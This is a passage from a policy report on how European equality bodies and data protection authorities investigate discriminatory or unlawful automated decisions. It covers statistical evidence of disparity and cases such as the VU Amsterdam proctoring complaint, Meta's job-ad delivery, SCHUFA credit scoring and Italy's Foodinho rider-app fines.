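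*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) explains that the burden of proof moves to the organisation once the complainant presents facts that give reason to suspect that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. These facts raise a presumption of discrimination, which the organisation can rebut by showing that there was no such disadvantage or that something unrelated caused it. If the discrimination is indirect, the organisation can also admit the disadvantage and justify the practice by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim proportionately. The law allows very few exceptions for direct discrimination, so an employer cannot usually defend it as good for business.

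Organisations often apply the opposite rule when they handle complaints themselves. Two lawyers at the Défenseur des droits, France's ombudsperson and equality body, report in its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) that employers too often demand proof from the person who reports discrimination.

According to *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), four kinds of evidence can raise the presumption, and any one of them may be enough:

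- statistics that show a significant gap between groups
- common sense, for example that a minimum height will exclude more women than men
- situation testing, in which matched applicants differ only in, say, their names (lawyers disagree on whether courts should accept it)
- inferences from the circumstances, such as an employer's refusal to explain a rejection.

Courts in the EU have seldom relied on statistics, except in cases about equal pay, age and redundancy, or racial segregation. Algorithms will probably change this, since common sense is little help in judging a model that combines hundreds of facts. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) predicts that statistics will be essential in such cases.

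The EU's equality directives do not prohibit discrimination based on low income. If a model gives poor neighbourhoods unfavourable scores, an equality body can act under them only if the model also disadvantages a protected group, such as an ethnic minority. National law can go further. French law protects people whose economic situation makes them vulnerable, and in 2025 the Défenseur des droits used it against a university that required candidates for a part-time teaching post to have a minimum income. The university dropped the condition.

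### A filter that rejects more women than men

Suppose an employer's computer filter rejects job applications from 300 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men. The rejection rate for women is 1.5 times the rate for men. An investigator first needs to know whether chance could explain the gap.

If the filter treated everyone alike, it would reject about 25% of each group. Luck alone would typically push two groups of 1,000 about 1.9 percentage points apart. The real gap is 10 points, or 5.2 times as large. Statisticians call this number z:

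z = (0.30 − 0.20) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 5.2

A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in four million. By convention, statisticians stop attributing a gap to chance when z is about 2, a level that chance alone would produce one time in twenty.

Suppose a smaller employer uses the same filter, and it rejects 30 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men. The ratio is still 1.5, but chance alone would typically produce a gap of 6.1 points between groups of this size, so z is only about 1.6. A gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about one time in ten. The employer could fairly argue that the figures do not prove discrimination, even though the filter is just as unfair as before. At these rejection rates, the investigator would need about 145 people in each group to reach the conventional threshold. A single employer may never receive that many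 applicants from a very small minority.

The result also depends on the choice of measure. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, flags a selection process if one group's success rate is below 80% of another's. This filter lets through 70% of women and 80% of men. The women's rate is 87.5% of the men's, so the rule would not flag the filter, despite a z of 5.2. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* notes that British courts often resist fixed thresholds, partly to avoid relying too heavily on data.

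The larger employer might answer the presumption with a breakdown by driving licence:

| | Women rejected | Men rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Without a licence | 250 of 500 (50%) | 125 of 250 (50%) |
| With a licence | 50 of 500 (10%) | 75 of 750 (10%) |
| All applicants | 300 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |

Women and men with the same licence status do equally well, so the whole gap arises because fewer women have a licence. The employer has explained the disadvantage but has not removed it, and must still justify preferring drivers. A courier firm could probably do so easily, but a call centre with identical figures would probably lose.

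Ms Varga, one of the 300 rejected women, does not have these figures. She has only a rejection email, which 200 men also received. Even the full table would not prove that she was rejected because she is a woman. The filter would still have rejected 200 women if it had treated them like men, and the totals do not show whether she is one of those 200 or one of the other 100. Her chances of success may therefore depend on whether the equality body examines the filter or only her own application.

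### The exam software at VU Amsterdam

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, had to make that choice in a complaint about exam software. Its rulings are not binding, and it cannot impose fines or award damages, according to *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology.

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam, took her exams at home in 2020/21 because of the pandemic. The university used Proctorio, a program that checked for a face on the webcam before it let a student see the questions. Pocornie repeatedly got the messages "face not found" and "room too dark", and she took her exams with a lamp shining in her face. The program also shut her out during exams, and she had to log in again.

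On 9 December 2022 the Institute ruled that Pocornie had raised a presumption of discrimination, the first time anyone had done so before it in a case about an algorithm. PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) reproduces the Institute's announcement. Pocornie had no real opportunity to examine the software, and the EU Court of Justice has held that people in such a position may rely on more general data. The Institute therefore relied on academic research showing that face detection generally works less well on people with darker skin, and on the undisputed fact that the software had caused her trouble on several occasions.

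In its defence, the university had relied on a denial of discrimination from Proctorio's supplier, which cited a study it had commissioned from an outside party. The study was not public, so nobody could check it. The university also said its login data showed that Pocornie had not had exceptional trouble. The Institute found the data incomplete because they lacked sufficient comparison with other students, and gave the university ten weeks to provide better evidence.

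On 17 October 2023 the Institute accepted the university's new evidence and ruled that Pocornie had not had more problems than other students, and that her problems had other causes, such as a poor internet connection or her glasses. It added that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations, as Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023) reports.

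In its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom pointed out that one of the university's own professors had written the statistical report. The group had analysed the report for the Racism and Technology Center, which supported Pocornie, and argued that the report did not prove the software free of discrimination. Bits of Freedom also criticised the Institute for looking at Pocornie's case in isolation.

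The second criticism seems the more important. The Institute was right that general research cannot settle what happened to one student. But showing that she had no more trouble than the average student doesn't settle it either, because she might have had less trouble with lighter skin. She wore glasses, for example, and the software may have worked less well with glasses on a dark face than on a light one. Nobody could detect this from the login records without also knowing the other students' skin colour. A more direct test would be to have students with different skin tones log in from the same room, with the same light, connection and glasses.

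The Institute did not blame the university for failing to test the software for discrimination before using it. It accepted that the university had relied on information from Proctorio under the pressure of the pandemic, according to *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint* in Ad Valvas, the university's independent newspaper.

Pocornie won on another point. The university's student ombudsman would not deal with her complaint and did not direct her to anyone who would. She had to approach several offices, and the university took seven months to act. The Institute attributed this delay to racial discrimination, Ad Valvas reports. VU Amsterdam apologised, although its statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), refers only to insufficient care. Complainants usually have the dates and correspondence needed to prove a delay, but the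 university and its supplier held almost all the evidence on the software.

### Testing who sees a job advertisement

Global Witness, a campaign group based in London, avoided this problem by producing its own data. In 2022 and 2023 it paid Facebook to show job advertisements in the Netherlands, France, the United Kingdom, Ireland, India and South Africa. The advertisements were for real vacancies from the job site Indeed and used gender-neutral pictures and wording, Berty Bannor of the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann said in an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the group got its results from Ad Manager, the Facebook tool that shows advertisers who has seen their advertisements.

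MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men made up 90.9% of the people who saw advertisements for jobs such as mechanic, while women made up 78.6% of those who saw advertisements for jobs such as preschool teacher. If equal numbers of men and women use Facebook, a man was about ten times as likely as a woman to see the mechanic advertisements. A moderate imbalance between male and female users could not explain a gap of that size.

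Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann took these figures to the Institute, which published Opinion 2025-17 on 18 February 2025. Their lawyers at Prakken d'Oliveira summarise its reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Showing job advertisements is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta, which owns Facebook, may not discriminate in providing it. The research raised a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut.

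Meta acknowledged that data on users' gender can be part of the algorithm, and did not disprove that this could reinforce stereotypes. The algorithm learns from what people click on. If more men than women click on a few advertisements for mechanics, it may show the next ones mainly to men, which gives women fewer chances to click. The Institute concluded that Meta must monitor its algorithm for such stereotyping and counteract it. This is stricter than the standard it had applied to VU Amsterdam, but a university that bought software in an emergency is less able to check it than a company that runs its own.

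Meta has publicly defended itself by saying that advertisers may not target job advertisements by gender. Dotto (2025), reporting for CNN, quotes a spokesperson saying this in 2023 and adds that the restriction applies in more than 40 European countries and territories. The restriction doesn't answer the complaint, because Global Witness was testing how Meta's system chooses who sees an advertisement after the advertiser has made its own choices. If anything, it strengthens the complaint, since an advertiser who could not choose to target men cannot be responsible for an audience that is 91% male.

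Meta could have made a better argument about relevance. Employers want to reach people who are likely to apply, and most users would rather see jobs that interest them. Both aims are legitimate. But the system would have to pursue them proportionately, and that is hard to show without measuring how many interested women never see the advertisement.

The same research led to a second ruling. Two French organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, complained with Global Witness to the Défenseur des droits, which found indirect sex discrimination on 10 October 2025. HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes the Défenseur's reasoning that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender". This wording sounds more like direct discrimination, which a company can rarely justify. Direct and indirect discrimination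 are difficult to distinguish when a system uses gender as only one signal among many, and neither body needed to distinguish them strictly because Meta had not justified the result.

In its decision, the Défenseur des droits made recommendations to Meta Ireland and Facebook France and gave the company three months to act, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported that Meta rejected the decision within weeks. The Défenseur des droits cannot force a company to comply with a recommendation. If the company ignores it, the office can formally tell it to act by a deadline, and then publish a report in France's official gazette that names the company. Publication may not greatly worry a company that has already publicly rejected the finding.

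Dutch organisations seem more willing to cooperate. Just over three quarters of the Institute's discrimination findings lead to measures, according to an evaluation summarised in a Dutch government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of parliament. That rate covers all kinds of discrimination and mostly reflects ordinary employers, schools and shops, so it is a poor guide to how a global platform will respond.

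### A dating app that reported itself

The Institute also lets organisations ask for a ruling on their own conduct. The Dutch dating app Breeze did so in 2023 because it suspected that its matching algorithm disadvantaged dark-skinned people. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) analyses the ruling.

Breeze has about 30,000 monthly active users and shows each a handful of profiles a day. A learned model chooses these profiles by estimating how likely two people are to like each other, based on their profile text and past likes but not their photos. Breeze does not ask users about their ethnicity. In a survey, some users complained that they saw too little ethnic diversity. Breeze then examined its app and concluded that the app was probably showing dark-skinned people less often.

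In its explanation, the company assumed that many people prefer to date within their own ethnic group. Even if everyone shares this preference equally, profiles from the smaller group will appeal to fewer users. Suppose 90 of every 100 users have light skin, and every user likes 30% of the profiles from their own group and 20% from the other. A light-skinned person's profile would then appeal to 29% of users, and a dark-skinned person's to 21%. An algorithm that shows each user only a few profiles a day, starting with the likeliest matches, would show mostly light-skinned people and could turn this modest difference into a large one.

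The Institute accepted this account without testing it. It found no direct discrimination, because the algorithm had no data on ethnicity or skin colour, but it did find indirect discrimination. Users may have any preferences, but a company may not offer a service that works less well for one ethnic group. Because Breeze offered no justification, the Institute told the company that it was both allowed and required to change the algorithm.

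De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the Institute cited no research for the assumptions it accepted, though studies from the United States and Europe make them plausible. They also note that the Institute never decided whether the discrimination was illegal, because it thought Breeze's questions did not require it to. This is hard to reconcile with telling the company that it must act. Breeze might have had a justification that it saw no reason to raise, since it wanted permission to change the algorithm.

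Breeze had also asked whether it could improve dark-skinned users' chances without illegally favouring them. The Institute held that correcting a disadvantage gives them a more equal position, not a privileged one. This may be the most useful part of the ruling for other companies, some of which might otherwise leave a known bias alone for fear of complaints from the users it favours. It helps less with measurement, because a company that doesn't know its users' ethnicity cannot easily check whether its correction has gone too far or not far enough.

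### Two complaints about credit

Discrimination is much easier to prove when a system scores people directly on a protected characteristic. The credit company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish man who wanted to buy building materials online. It had not assessed his own finances. Its scoring system gave him points for his age, sex, first language and place of residence, using statistics on how reliably people in each category paid their debts. Women scored higher than men, and Swedish speakers higher than Finnish speakers.

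Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled in 2018 that this was direct discrimination on several grounds. It prohibited the practice and set a fine of 100,000 euros if the company did not comply. The Tribunal did not need a sample of applicants or a z value, because EU law lets complainants compare themselves with a hypothetical person and a points system makes that comparison easy to calculate. An investigator can change "man" to "woman", add up the points again and see whether the company would have granted the credit. A court would have trouble doing this with a learned model that was never given the applicant's sex but has inferred something similar from other data.

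The inquiry into the Apple Card, a credit card that Goldman Sachs issued for Apple, began with a comparison between two real people. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Others reported similar differences. This looked to most readers like strong evidence of sex discrimination, and it would have been a reasonable basis for a presumption of discrimination.

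The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks in the state, obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. In March 2021 it reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women, whether intentional or not. Differences in income, debt and credit history explained the decisions in the cases it examined. Spouses who share their money can still have very different credit histories, such as when one holds the accounts and the other only has permission to use them. The Department did criticise the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency, which made it hard for people to find out why they had received a low limit.

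The result depends partly on which differences count as legitimate. Comparing women only with men of similar income and credit history is like comparing applicants with the same licence status in the filter example. If women have shorter credit histories because their husbands used to hold the accounts, the comparison counts that disadvantage as an explanation. A lender has a good argument that credit history predicts repayment, but that is a justification for a gap, and the lender should have to support it with evidence. Even so, the Department's inquiry answered the complainants far better than more anecdotes could have, because it also covered people who had not complained.

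### Who can gather the figures

Outsiders can test a system that is open to anyone who pays or signs up. Global Witness needed only some advertisements and the audience figures that Facebook gives every customer. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an American news organisation, bought a housing advertisement on Facebook and found that they could exclude people by "ethnic affinity". Such tests are cheap compared with a lawsuit and don't need the company's cooperation, though a company can make them harder by changing its tools or terms of use.

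Outsiders cannot test a system that works only within one organisation. A student cannot put hundreds of invented students through a real exam, and a job applicant sees the result of only one application. An equality body with the power to demand information is therefore well placed to get the figures. It can ask an employer for its hiring filter's results by sex or, where the employer has records, by ethnic origin. If the employer does not keep the data, the equality body can ask for a test. The new EU directive and the AI Act's documentation rules should help, but someone on its staff must know which figures to request and how to check the answer.

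The volume of complaints also limits what such a body can do. The Défenseur des droits received 6,362 discrimination complaints in 2025 and issued 100 decisions with recommendations across all its fields, including public services, children's rights and policing. It resolves most cases by mediation. Mediation may suit Ms Varga if the employer agrees to reconsider her application, but mediation over one application is unlikely to produce the other 1,999 results.

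Groups can pool what their members know, and a ruling by France's highest civil court may help them. The case was a group claim of union discrimination, which France's Defender of Rights had supported with its own analysis. The court held that the divided burden of proof applies to group claims too, and that judges must consider the facts together rather than one by one. This suits algorithm cases, where each person's experience is weak evidence on its own. VU Amsterdam would have found it harder to rebut complaints from ten students with dark skin who had all needed a lamp than a complaint from one.

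### The change of policy in the United States

American law calls unintentional discrimination of this kind "disparate impact". In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate liability for disparate impact as far as possible, and told agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which takes workers' discrimination complaints, then decided to close, by the end of September, complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its own rules against unintentional discrimination by organisations that receive federal money.

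According to the order, this liability pushes employers to consider race so that their figures look balanced, which is itself unfair to individuals. Breeze's second question raised a similar worry, and the Dutch Institute took the opposite view. The argument is strongest if the law treats a gap in the figures as proof of discrimination. American and EU law both let the employer justify the gap, as a courier firm could by justifying its preference for drivers. An employer may still prefer to avoid the cost of defending itself.

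The order did not change the statutes, so workers can still sue over disparate impact, which Congress wrote into employment law in 1991. But they have lost an agency that could investigate free of charge and demand an employer's data. That loss matters most in cases about algorithms, where workers seldom have evidence that anyone intended to discriminate.

States can fill part of the gap. *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025) describes a civil rights group's case in Washington, D.C., over Meta's alleged distribution of education advertisements by race. The group relies on local discrimination and consumer protection laws, and the court has called the alleged conduct "archetypal" discrimination. As with the job advertisements in Europe, Meta distributed these advertisements to the public, so outsiders have something to examine.

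BNN Bloomberg's *Meta lawsuit highlights issues on discriminatory AI tools* (2026) reports that a group of Meta employees is suing the company, alleging that it used discriminatory AI tools to choose whom to lay off. Their claim is harder to prove because a campaign group cannot buy access to a layoff tool to test it. To show a gap between groups, the employees would need the tool's results for everyone it assessed, including the colleagues who kept their jobs, and Meta holds those results.

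## How data protection authorities examine automated decisions

A data protection authority can begin by examining what an organisation did with one person's data, whereas an equality body may need results for thousands of people before it can judge a single case.

### The four questions

1. **Did the organisation use the data lawfully?** It needs a legal ground, such as a contract, a statutory duty or the person's consent. The data must also be accurate and no more than the task requires.
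2. **Did a computer alone make the decision?** Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing".
3. **Did the decision have a legal effect, or affect the person about as seriously?** The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.
4. **Was there an exception, and did the organisation offer the safeguards?** Article 22 forbids such decisions unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has expressly agreed. The person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. They can also demand the explanation that the EU Court described in the Dun & Bradstreet case (C-203/22).

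If the answer to the second or third question is no, Article 22 does not apply, but the ordinary rules on personal data still do. Organisations therefore have a strong reason to claim that a member of staff made the decision. Under guidelines that Europe's authorities adopted in 2018, a token check does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

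The computer stopped Ms Dunne's benefit before anyone had looked at her case, so Article 22 applies. The benefit office would need a statute that authorises automation and protects claimants. It would probably cite the clerk's review as that protection, but the clerk looked only at the total of 1,800 euros. An authority could find a breach on that basis without deciding whether the calendar-month rule was a correct reading of benefits law.

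### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

It is harder to say who made a decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it a negative report on her. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

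OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. In June 2020 the authority rejected her complaint because it saw no proof that SCHUFA had broken the German rules on scoring. She challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether a score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU answered the question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), more than five years after the complaint. The judges held that the word "decision" can include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The scoring also affected OQ seriously because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Calculating the score was therefore itself an automated decision.

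The Court was worried that the law would have a gap if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

The ruling applies only where the lender "draws strongly" on the score, and the Court set no numerical threshold. To apply it, an authority has to find out how lenders use the score. If a bank rejected 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, the score clearly decided the outcome. If it lent to 400 of them after looking at their payslips, SCHUFA could reasonably argue that the bank decided. The evidence is in the bank's files, so the authority may have to investigate the bank even if nobody complained about it.

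The ruling's reasoning applies well beyond credit. On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's authority pointed out that organisations often use AI systems in a similar way, to prepare decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. In September 2025, Austria's authority applied Article 22 to a credit agency's score in the "RiskIndicator" case, which noyb brought. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that an energy supplier had rejected noyb's client on the basis of the score, which came from the agency KSV1870. The authority issued its decision 13 months after the complaint.

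The law firm Michalsons explains that OQ's case went back to the Wiesbaden court, which still had to decide whether German law authorised the scoring. The judges had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates how companies use a score, not how an agency produces one.

### Foodinho: an inspection of the riders' app

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice investigated Foodinho, the Italian arm of the Spanish delivery company Glovo. The first investigation began in July 2019 with an inspection that the Garante carried out on its own initiative. According to GRC World Forums, which publishes on corporate compliance, this was one of several inspections of Italy's main food delivery companies.

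The inspectors found two automated systems. One gave each rider an "excellence score", and riders with higher scores got shifts first. The other, called Jarvis, assigned the orders. Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's analysis, gives the score's weights as 35% for working at busy times, 35% for productivity, 15% for customers' ratings, 10% for orders delivered and 5% for ratings from business partners. Inside Privacy's *Italian Supervisory Authority Fines Foodinho Over Its Use of Performance Management Algorithms* reports that the Garante found Foodinho had not protected riders against discriminatory automated decisions. In July 2021 the Garante announced a fine of 2.6 million euros and ordered the company to change its algorithms, according to Euronews (2021). Foodinho had 60 days to make most of the changes and 90 days to finish changing the algorithms.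 It challenged the decision in court, and the case was still open at the end of 2023.

The second inquiry began with press reports. Sebastian Galassi, a rider in Florence, died after a road accident on 1 October 2022 while making a delivery. An employee closed his account, and the system automatically sent him a message saying that his account was no longer active. The employee had chosen "other" as the reason, since the software's list did not include death.

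The Garante's formal decision, *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), describes how officers from a privacy unit of Italy's financial police visited Foodinho three times between December 2022 and July 2023. They had the company's staff log in to the live platform, run searches and export the results. According to QuotidianoPiù (2024), an Italian business newspaper, the last visit followed a tip-off from a group of computer experts about the riders' app.

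The visits revealed facts that were not in the company's privacy notice. The app recorded riders' locations when it was running in the background and, until August 2023, even when riders had not opened it. The database contained a second rating that the company's representatives could not at first explain. It was left over from an older version of the app and showed the same invented value, 4.5, for every rider in Italy. Foodinho had said that it did not deactivate riders in Italy for passing orders on to others, but its staff had recorded that as a reason for deactivating riders.

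Foodinho denied that the score seriously affected anyone, since riders could choose their own shifts. The inspectors obtained figures on how full each shift was and found that some shifts in Rome and Milan filled up every day, so riders with low scores, who had to book later, lost work. The company had undermined its own argument by explaining that it penalised riders who missed a shift because they had kept others from working it.

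On whether humans made the decisions, Foodinho relied on an expert report. The Garante checked the report against the data:

| What the company's experts counted | What the Garante objected |
|---|---|
| 198 manual changes in seven days | Staff had adjusted existing scores and shifts, not awarded the scores, and thousands of riders were working |
| The average speed at which staff checked new riders' documents | The detailed data showed peaks too fast for the experts' own idea of human work |
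| 3,768 deactivations between March and 20 December 2022, a manageable workload | The company's system showed 6,369 for the whole year, nearly 40% more per day, plus 53,861 temporary blocks |
| Deactivations linked to a staff member's email address | The search excluded any that the system had carried out alone |

The last objection is the most damaging, because the experts had searched only for cases that involved a human and then reported human involvement as a finding. The Garante noticed this because it had the text of the database query. An authority that reviews only the finished report on human oversight could easily miss such a mistake.

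The Garante concluded that the scores, the assignment of orders, the blocks and some deactivations were all automated decisions. Foodinho argued that its contracts with riders made these decisions necessary. The Garante replied that this did not matter, because it was faulting Foodinho for the missing safeguards. For example, riders could object to a customer's bad rating but could not see which order it came from, so they had little basis for an objection.

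Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho 5 million euros in a case that affected more than 35,000 riders, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024). The Garante also banned the company from using riders' facial recognition data. This time Foodinho did not contest the orders, paid a reduced fine and received 90 extra days to comply, the University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports.

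The company had broken Article 22(3), the same rule the Garante had enforced against it in 2021. Its appeal may explain part of the delay, but three years after the first order, riders still lacked a proper way to contest the algorithm's decisions. The second inquiry started only because a rider's death was in the news.

### The Dutch tax authority: unlawful data

The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority twice, both times after press reports. The first fine, in December 2021, was 2.75 million euros for how officials had used nationality in the childcare benefits affair. The second, in April 2022, was 3.7 million euros for a separate list of suspected fraudsters, known as FSV, which named more than 270,000 people. Many did not know they were on it, and some entries were wrong or out of date.

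Both fines rested on the first of the four questions. The tax authority had no legal basis for much of what it stored, so the data protection authority did not need to establish whether a computer or an official had made each decision. This is often the quickest way to act against a selection system, because an organisation cannot justify storing data unlawfully by showing that a human looked at it. However, the people affected learn much less about what the system did to them. A fine on a government department also only transfers money from one public body to another, and none of it went to the parents.

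### Hamburg: refusals that nobody explained

Hamburg's case began with complaints after a financial company's computer rejected several customers' online credit card applications despite their good credit ratings. When the customers asked why, they got answers too general to understand. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a press release from the city's data protection authority, announced a fine of 492,000 euros in September 2025.

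According to its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, HmbBfDI expects companies to explain automated decisions at two points. When a company collects the data, it must explain the criteria its system uses. If a rejected applicant later asks, the company must also say which factors were decisive in that person's case. Without this explanation, applicants have little chance of contesting a refusal because they do not know what to dispute.

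During the proceedings, the company and the authority worked out new wording for the rejections that would be clear to applicants and still protect legitimate business secrets. The authority reduced the fine considerably in return for this cooperation, and the company accepted it. This outcome probably helps future applicants more than a larger fine followed by years in court would have. But the authority imposed the fine for the missing explanations and did not find that the rejections themselves were wrong.

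Berlin's data protection authority had already fined a bank 300,000 euros in May 2023 for not explaining an automated credit card refusal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision*. The Hamburg company could therefore have known that it risked a fine.

### Complaints that cross borders

People can complain to the authority in their own country even if the company is based elsewhere in the EU. The authority where the company has its main base then leads the case, and the others can object to its draft decision. This "one-stop shop" spares companies from dealing with every authority, but it has been slow. *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that authorities had different rules on what counted as a valid complaint and how to run an investigation.

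Companies can also dispute which authority is in charge. In 2023 Foodinho told the Garante that it had no power to decide, because the Spanish parent owned the platform and determined how it worked. A year earlier, Foodinho had told the inspectors that it was responsible for the data of riders in Italy and that the parent only processed that data on its behalf. The Garante went ahead. During the first inquiry, it had opened a joint operation on the parent company with its Spanish counterpart.

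The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025) sets time limits for cross-border cases. It took effect in January 2026 but covers only cases that start after 2 April 2027. It also introduces common criteria for accepting a complaint, which should end some early arguments, and a way to settle simple complaints early. A shared electronic file will give the other authorities more information before they object to a draft, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*.

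*New Era for Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, points out that the regulation does not cover cases within one country. It would therefore not have helped OQ, whose complaint about a German company spent almost 20 months with a German authority. The regulation also does not limit how long courts take, which was the longer part of her wait.

### How many complaints lead to enforcement

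In January 2025, noyb calculated that 1.3% of cases before the EU's data protection authorities end in a fine. Critics of the UK's ICO cite an even lower rate in the dispute over its triage. If companies know that a complaint almost never leads to a fine, they have little reason to explain their decisions before an authority gets involved.

As with the ICO, a count of fines leaves out complaints that end with an organisation correcting or disclosing data. Some complaints are also unfounded. A woman complained to the Hamburg authority after her insurer reported her to a database that insurers use to spot possible fraud. She had blamed her animal for damage that an expert attributed to temperature changes. The authority found the entry lawful because she had presented a guess as a fact, and a court agreed in September 2025.

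The authorities mainly reply that they cannot keep up. Hesse received 6,070 complaints in 2025, 58% more than the year before (heise online, *State data protection officers report record complaints and data breaches*). Schleswig-Holstein, a much smaller state, recorded 2,276 cases, up from 1,628 (ULD, *Datenschutzbericht für das Jahr 2025*, 2026). Because a fine takes far more work than a letter, the share of complaints that end in a fine will probably fall further unless the authorities get more staff.

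Authorities' choice of targets matters as well as their workload. In the first nine months of 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority concluded 15 fine proceedings, for a total of about 775,000 euros. Six concerned police officers and other public employees who had looked people up in official databases without a work reason, which is easy to prove from the access logs. Only one concerned an automated decision, and it accounted for almost two thirds of the total. Thomas Fuchs, the Hamburg commissioner, argues that companies should face a noticeable penalty when they systematically fail to answer people, especially about complex algorithms.

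The percentage also leaves out the largest cases. All four Italian and Dutch fines came from inquiries that began with press reports or the authority's own plans, and each was at least five times the size of Hamburg's. An authority that spent all its time on individual complaints might never have opened those inquiries. But relying only on such inquiries is also risky, because authorities learned of the problem facing OQ and the Hamburg applicants only through their complaints.

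Complainants can challenge an authority's refusal in court. In OQ's case, SCHUFA argued that a court could check only whether the authority had dealt with the complaint, but the CJEU held that courts must fully review the authority's decision. This is a stronger right than British complainants have after the *Delo* ruling, though few people will go to court over a phone contract or a credit card.

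### Changes in the law

The SCHUFA ruling widened Article 22, and new legislation is now tightening its rules in some respects and loosening them in others. The EU's directive on platform work, published two days before the Garante's 2024 decision, is stricter for companies like Foodinho. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, so a platform can no longer block riders automatically and offer a review afterwards. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

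The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 to amend the GDPR would loosen the rule for everyone else. At present, a company that relies on a contract must show that the automated decision is necessary for it, and an authority can object that a member of staff could have decided instead. The proposal would rule out that objection. This would make it easier to defend instant online credit decisions, where few customers want to wait for a person to decide. It would also make human review after the decision a more important safeguard, and Foodinho has twice failed to provide it.

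The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 went further, replacing the general ban with permission to automate decisions on almost any legal ground, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. Organisations must still tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The Act counts a decision as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what that means. If they set a low standard, a clerk's glance at a screen could be enough to deny these protections to someone in Ms Dunne's position in the UK.

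## Technical staff, tools and outside experts

The Garante could reject Foodinho's expert report because someone on its side could read a database query. Many complaint bodies may have nobody with that skill. The technical skill an office needs depends on how deeply it examines a system.

### Three depths of examination

An investigator can read a system's rules, run test cases through it, or analyse the results it has produced for many people.

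| | Reading the rules | Running test cases | Analysing results or a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the rule match the statute? | What does the system do with unusual cases? | Whom does it get wrong, and how often? |
| Skills | Administrative law; following a process map | Software testing; knowledge of the benefit or service | Statistics and databases; machine learning for a learned model |
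| Access | Current and past rules, policy papers | A test copy, or staff who operate the system while investigators watch | Records of everyone assessed; sometimes the model itself |
| Who has done it | Commonwealth Ombudsman, on cancelled payments | The Garante, in part, on the riders' app | Taxpayer Advocate, on refund filters |

Reading the rules is mostly legal work. In its guide on automation, the Commonwealth Ombudsman lists signs that a statute calls for human judgement, such as the word "may", a choice between several options, or a broad standard like "fit and proper person". An investigator can mark every such passage in the Act and look for the step at which a person dealt with it. In the Australian cancellations, this would have turned up a "may" that no person dealt with at any step. The investigator has to follow a flow chart and question IT staff, but doesn't have to write code.

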